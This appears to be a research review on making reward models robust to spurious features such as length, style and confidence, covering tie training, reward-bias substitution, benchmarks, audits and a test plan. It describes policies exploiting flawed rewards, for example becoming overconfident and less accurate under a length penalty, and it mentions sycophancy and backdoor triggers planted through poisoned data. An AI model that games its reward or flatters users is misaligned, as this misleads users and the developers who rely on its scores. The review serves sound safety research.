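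The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the pick-up task and always blue in another task. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy on the pick-up task was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons. But in a set of four tasks, reasons helped in two and hurt in one.

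The experiment also supports varying the suspected feature during collection. A reward model trained only on the pick-up task scored 54% after the colour swap. Training on all four tasks, two with larger red cubes and two with larger blue ones, raised this to 71% without any reasons, although that model also had more training data.

The researchers generated the reasons automatically, and in the cube tasks they always named the right feature. But a person comparing two chatbot answers might say they preferred one for its clarity when they were actually swayed by its headings. ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to whatever the language model associates with clarity, which might include the headings.

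Each method depends on different knowledge:

| Method | What the team must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Four-cell design | Which feature to suspect, and how to vary quality separately |
| Tie training | Which feature to vary, and which responses are equally good |
| *Selective Tie Learning* | The same, plus scores from a model trained on the ordinary pairs |
| Kim and colleagues | That length is the problem, and how to change it without changing the meaning |
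| RRM | Which responses belong to other prompts |
| Yamamoto and Kawahara | Which responses are factually right, and that style differs consistently |
| ReCouPLe | The true reason for at least some choices |

### Objections and replies

Tie training lets someone declare two answers equally good, but the answers don't have to be exactly equal. Moya and colleagues found in a simulation that slightly unequal ties still suppressed spurious weights. In the example with weights of 0.94 and 0.12, suppose the tied answers differed randomly in quality, with a tenth of the variance found in ordinary pairs. The weights would be 0.90 on quality and 0.13 on length, nearly as good as before. But if the ties varied in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on quality would fall to 0.69, lower than without any ties.

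Consistent mistakes in labelling ties are more serious. For example, readers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disliked padded answers, so labelling such pairs as ties would teach a reward model not to penalize padding. A team can catch these mistakes by first having people judge a sample of the proposed ties. If people consistently prefer one version for a reason the developer endorses, the pair isn't a tie and should keep its human label.

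If an edit meant to change length also adds jargon, random labels limit the damage because the model learns to ignore both length and jargon. An accidental change in quality is still a problem. Fixed labels carry an additional risk. In the equal-length pairs that Kim and colleagues built, the response edited by GPT-4o-mini always lost, so a reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o-mini's wording. They checked the edits with a classifier, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them. When a program can't make an edit exactly, a team could use several rewriting models and have people check a sample.

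A harder objection is that these methods mostly treat features someone has already thought of. Suppressing length could even increase the reward model's weight on an unlisted feature that tends to accompany length, such as the number of headings, just as it increased the weight on quality in the example. Moya and colleagues suggest editing responses along several plausible features at once, or using pairs from other prompts when no features are obvious candidates. Audits like the one by Movva and colleagues can add unexpected features to the list, but none of these measures guarantees that the list is complete.

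The evidence for tie training also comes mostly from artificial tasks with small models and strong, deliberately created correlations. Researchers need such tasks because they have to know which answer is really better. Ties helped in linear models, small neural networks and two families of language models, but the language-model experiments tested how well a DPO-trained model ranked prepared responses. They don't show how much ties would help with ordinary human comparisons, or how a policy would behave after reinforcement learning against the improved reward model.

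### A protocol for collecting new data

A team could combine these methods in the following order. The later steps have the most direct experimental support, though mainly from controlled tasks.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the intended qualities and list features that might stand in for them, using audits of earlier datasets. | Partial. Audits have found unexpected features, but they also miss some. |
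| 2. Sample responses and count how often they differ on each listed feature before paying for labels. | None needed, because this is a direct count. |
| 3. Collect ordinary comparisons, and add pairs from all four cells for the most worrying features. Randomise the display order. | Indirect. Adding mismatched prompts helped reward models separate helpfulness from harmlessness. |
| 4. Ask for a short reason on some comparisons. | Only in simulated robotics, with automatically generated reasons. |
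| 5. Estimate annotators' preference for each feature from at least 385 pairs that differ only in that feature. | The sample size follows from statistics. |
| 6. Decide whether to reward the feature, and keep the human labels if so. | None. This is the developer's judgement. |
| 7. Set aside some pairs from every cell for testing. | Indirect. Ordinary test pairs hid most of the damage from correlated features. |
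| 8. For features that shouldn't earn reward, build a pool of ties and have people check a sample. | Partial. Simulations tolerated small differences in quality. |
| 9. Train on the ordinary pairs, then select the ties that this model scores most unequally. | Yes, in controlled tasks with language models of up to 4 billion parameters. |
| 10. Give the selected ties random labels and retrain from the original starting model, with ties as roughly 10% of the data at first. | Yes, in the same kind of task. The best share for human preference data is unknown. |

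## How can one tell whether a bias has been removed?

If a reward model retrained with ties no longer favours longer answers on held-out comparisons, that is a good sign. But the reward model will have to score responses written by the policy, and these will be unlike any in the test set.

If every correct answer in the test data sounds confident and every wrong answer sounds hesitant, a repaired reward model that gives a point for correctness will produce the same scores as one that gives a point for confidence. No test on those responses can tell the two models apart, even if the testers know which answers are right.

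Now developers use each one to train a policy on obscure questions. The starting model is correct half the time and confident half the time, but only 40% of its confident answers are correct. At β = 0.5, the exact solution to the training objective gives:

| Policy | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% |
| Optimised for correctness | 88% | 42% |
| Optimised for confidence | 42% | 88% |

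### The possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study repairs that reduce a reward's dependence on one spurious feature. They compare the policy that developers would get by optimising the original reward with the one they would get after the repair. The outcome depends on whether true quality changes and whether the policy's average on any *other* spurious feature changes:

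| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong, or because the feature carried useful information, as length sometimes does.

Some of the labels are debatable. A repair that made answers shorter without changing their quality would count as having no effect, even though a developer might want that result. The definition of substitution also covers changes in either direction, so a repair that made the policy less overconfident as well as less wordy would count as contaminated.

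### Why test responses can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know every response's true quality.

Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, and a repair that removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test responses. In the starting model's responses they are normally distributed with a variance of one, and length has correlation ρ_c with confidence and ρ_q with quality. The repair then changes the optimised policy's averages by

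change in confidence = −ρ_c/β and change in quality = −ρ_q/β

Four starting models lead to four outcomes at β = 1:

| ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the repair and the test responses are the same in every row, so the test scores are too. (The published proof uses a ρ_c of +0.5 in the middle rows, which makes confidence fall. The negative value is more natural if hedging takes extra words.)

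Ranking tests also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If a repair halves every gap, ranking accuracy stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. Its answers might then get shorter only because the optimisation was weaker.

Showing that a bias has been removed depends on test responses that differ from the starting model's own. If a team samples test responses from the starting model and knows β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, it can weight each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works only when optimisation is weak, meaning β is large. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, 10,000 weighted samples give about as much information as 3,700 ordinary ones at β = 0.5, about 180 at β = 0.25, and less than one at β = 0.1.

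Otherwise the team has to optimise a policy against each reward and measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true quality and the other spurious features on both policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from their definitions. The hard part is finding a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of features.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

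To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), for 600 steps at β = 0.02. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires written answers. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated how likely their answers were to be right.

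| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. A team that checked only those two results would have missed the problems at λ = 8. TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than without the penalty, while stated confidence was four points higher and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and sycophancy showed no clear trend.

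Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution and explain it as optimisation moving from length to confidence. The explanation is less well supported than the classification. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the policy earned more reward for confidence, or whether it refused more questions. The penalty may have harmed the model's recall directly, with a small rise in confidence as a side effect. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

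They also retested a 2025 fix by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how scores vary with length across a whole collection of responses and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But a reward model used to pick the best of several answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. All four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one of them and changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

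The direction-removal repair by Fein and colleagues did better. It improved the selected AlpacaEval answers for four of the five reward models, but for the fifth, the repaired choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original ones. (Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers.)

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by the reviewers' definition. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the retests just described. Twelve showed that the trained policy or the selected answers improved, but did not adequately track other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's responses.

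Missing measurements aren't evidence that a repair failed, and the gains in those 12 works still count in its favour. The standard is also strict, because almost any change to a reward will slightly alter some other feature. Lamparth and colleagues allow for this by treating changes within the margin of error as zero, but that makes it easier to find no other changes when a study is small and noisy. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, then require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

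### Does the criticism apply to changes in the data?

The impossibility proof covers repairs that edit an existing reward. A team that changes its preference data trains a new reward model, and Lamparth and colleagues don't prove that case separately, though they expect the same conclusion. The example of confidence and correctness supports this expectation, because no one can tell the two reward models apart from the test responses, however developers produced them. The criticism therefore applies to tie training and label flipping, which researchers have tested mainly by ranking prepared responses.

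Changing the data has an advantage over a fixed length penalty. The penalty lowers the score as much for each word of a useful explanation as for each word of padding, whereas a retrained model can learn the difference if the pairs show it. Pairs in which hesitant answers are correct would also have distinguished the two reward models in the example.

The results that Lamparth and colleagues collected for data changes are mixed:

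- Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. In a separate test of the same approach, the trained policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.
- RRM, which adds responses borrowed from other prompts, raised a policy's length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening its answers.
- A method that changed the weights of training pairs reduced the influence of those in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Accuracy on one set of easy pairs about harmless requests fell by 44 points.

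Fixed test pairs revealed the last of these failures, so they can show that a repair has gone wrong even though they can't prove that one has worked.

### What reward benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. It covers factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties section, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones.

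The ties section contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The result therefore depends partly on the size of the scores, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on their order.

The highest-scoring reward model in the benchmark's paper, at 84.1, was the Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward will still work after someone edits it.

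*RM-Bench* (2024) tests style more directly by including pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing length or formatting. Its top-ranked model averaged 70.1% accuracy overall, but it chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs where style favoured the better response and only 46.6% where style favoured the worse one.

Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better for some uses than for others. In *RM-Bench*'s own tests, models with higher scores were better at picking the best of several answers to code and maths problems. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse trained policies.

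Lamparth and colleagues describe a more systematic study, in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and results was 0.75 when the researchers used the reward models to select answers and 0.61 when they used them to train policies with PPO. Testing more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Prediction was probably easier in this study than it would be among several good reward models, because varying the noise made some models plainly worse than others.

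In a smaller comparison of four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies differed by only 1.2 points on average, and each came from a single run. *RewardBench 2* found that the match between reward model and policy also matters. Together, these results justify using a benchmark to reject poor reward models, but not to choose between good ones or to conclude that a bias has been removed.

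### Looking for features nobody listed

Tracking other features helps only if the team knows which ones to track, and two audits from 2026 can add to the list. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for small changes to the text that reverse a reward model's choice but should not change a person's. It makes three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrites the words that most affect the score, keeping their meaning, until the reward model's choice flips.
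- A program adds a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one.
- A program adds a trigger word to the prompt, which tests for a backdoor that someone has planted through poisoned training data.

The researchers then use a sparse autoencoder to break down the reward model's activations into features. For each feature, they measure the average difference between the two responses before and after the change to the text. They call a feature unstable if that difference shifts by more than a threshold. A classifier trained on these features detected reversed choices much better than one that used the raw activations. Suppressing the most affected features reduced wrong choices without retraining.

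This audit can show that a weakness exists, but not how often a policy would find it, because the rewriting continues until it succeeds. The added warnings are also a questionable test, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less when it comes with a warning that it may be misleading.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose surface patterns and write each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They keep patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another. They then edit a pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning and check whether the trained model's prediction changes.

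Checking whether a model relies on a pattern matters because it may not use every pattern in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two models that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. One relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and the other on six. For sentiment classification, they found no pattern that the models relied on. They also found patterns in *RewardBench 2* that predict which response is correct, but did not check whether any reward model uses them.

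### A minimal test plan

The following plan is based on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, with additions from the other evidence:

| Choice | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Policies | The starting model, a policy optimised against the old reward, and one optimised against the repaired reward. Repeat with a starting model from another family. |
| Optimisation strengths | Best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, then reinforcement learning at two values of β with at least four seeds each. |
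| Quality | Accuracy on questions with free-form answers, plus blind comparisons by people who did not label the training data. |
| Features | Length, stated confidence, agreement with false claims, formatting, refusals of harmless requests, and anything that audits have found. |
| Reward scores | Their standard deviation on the same responses before and after the repair. |

Selecting the best of several answers is an easy first test because it requires no training. Selecting the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers corresponds to KL divergences from the starting model of about 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2. The team should test several selection strengths because an effect can reverse direction between them, as it did in the sycophancy example with a few excellent corrections. If the repair has changed the spread of the scores, the team should also compare policies at equal KL divergence, so that it doesn't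 mistake weaker optimisation for a successful repair.

The length-penalty experiment shows why several seeds matter. For one policy, a test of 1,000 questions gives a margin of error of about 3 points. Yet the confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 ran from 29% to 52%. Most of that width came from differences among the four policies, so asking more questions would not have narrowed it much.

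Teams that reduce response length should especially check for sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour sycophancy, although the sycophancy test in their training experiment showed no clear effect.

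If quality falls while the tracked features stay the same, the team can try a weaker repair, such as one with half as many ties. If that improves quality, the original repair was too strong. If no weaker version helps, the feature it targeted probably carried information that users needed. If another spurious feature has grown, the team can collect pairs that separate it from quality, retrain, and repeat the whole plan, including the test for length.
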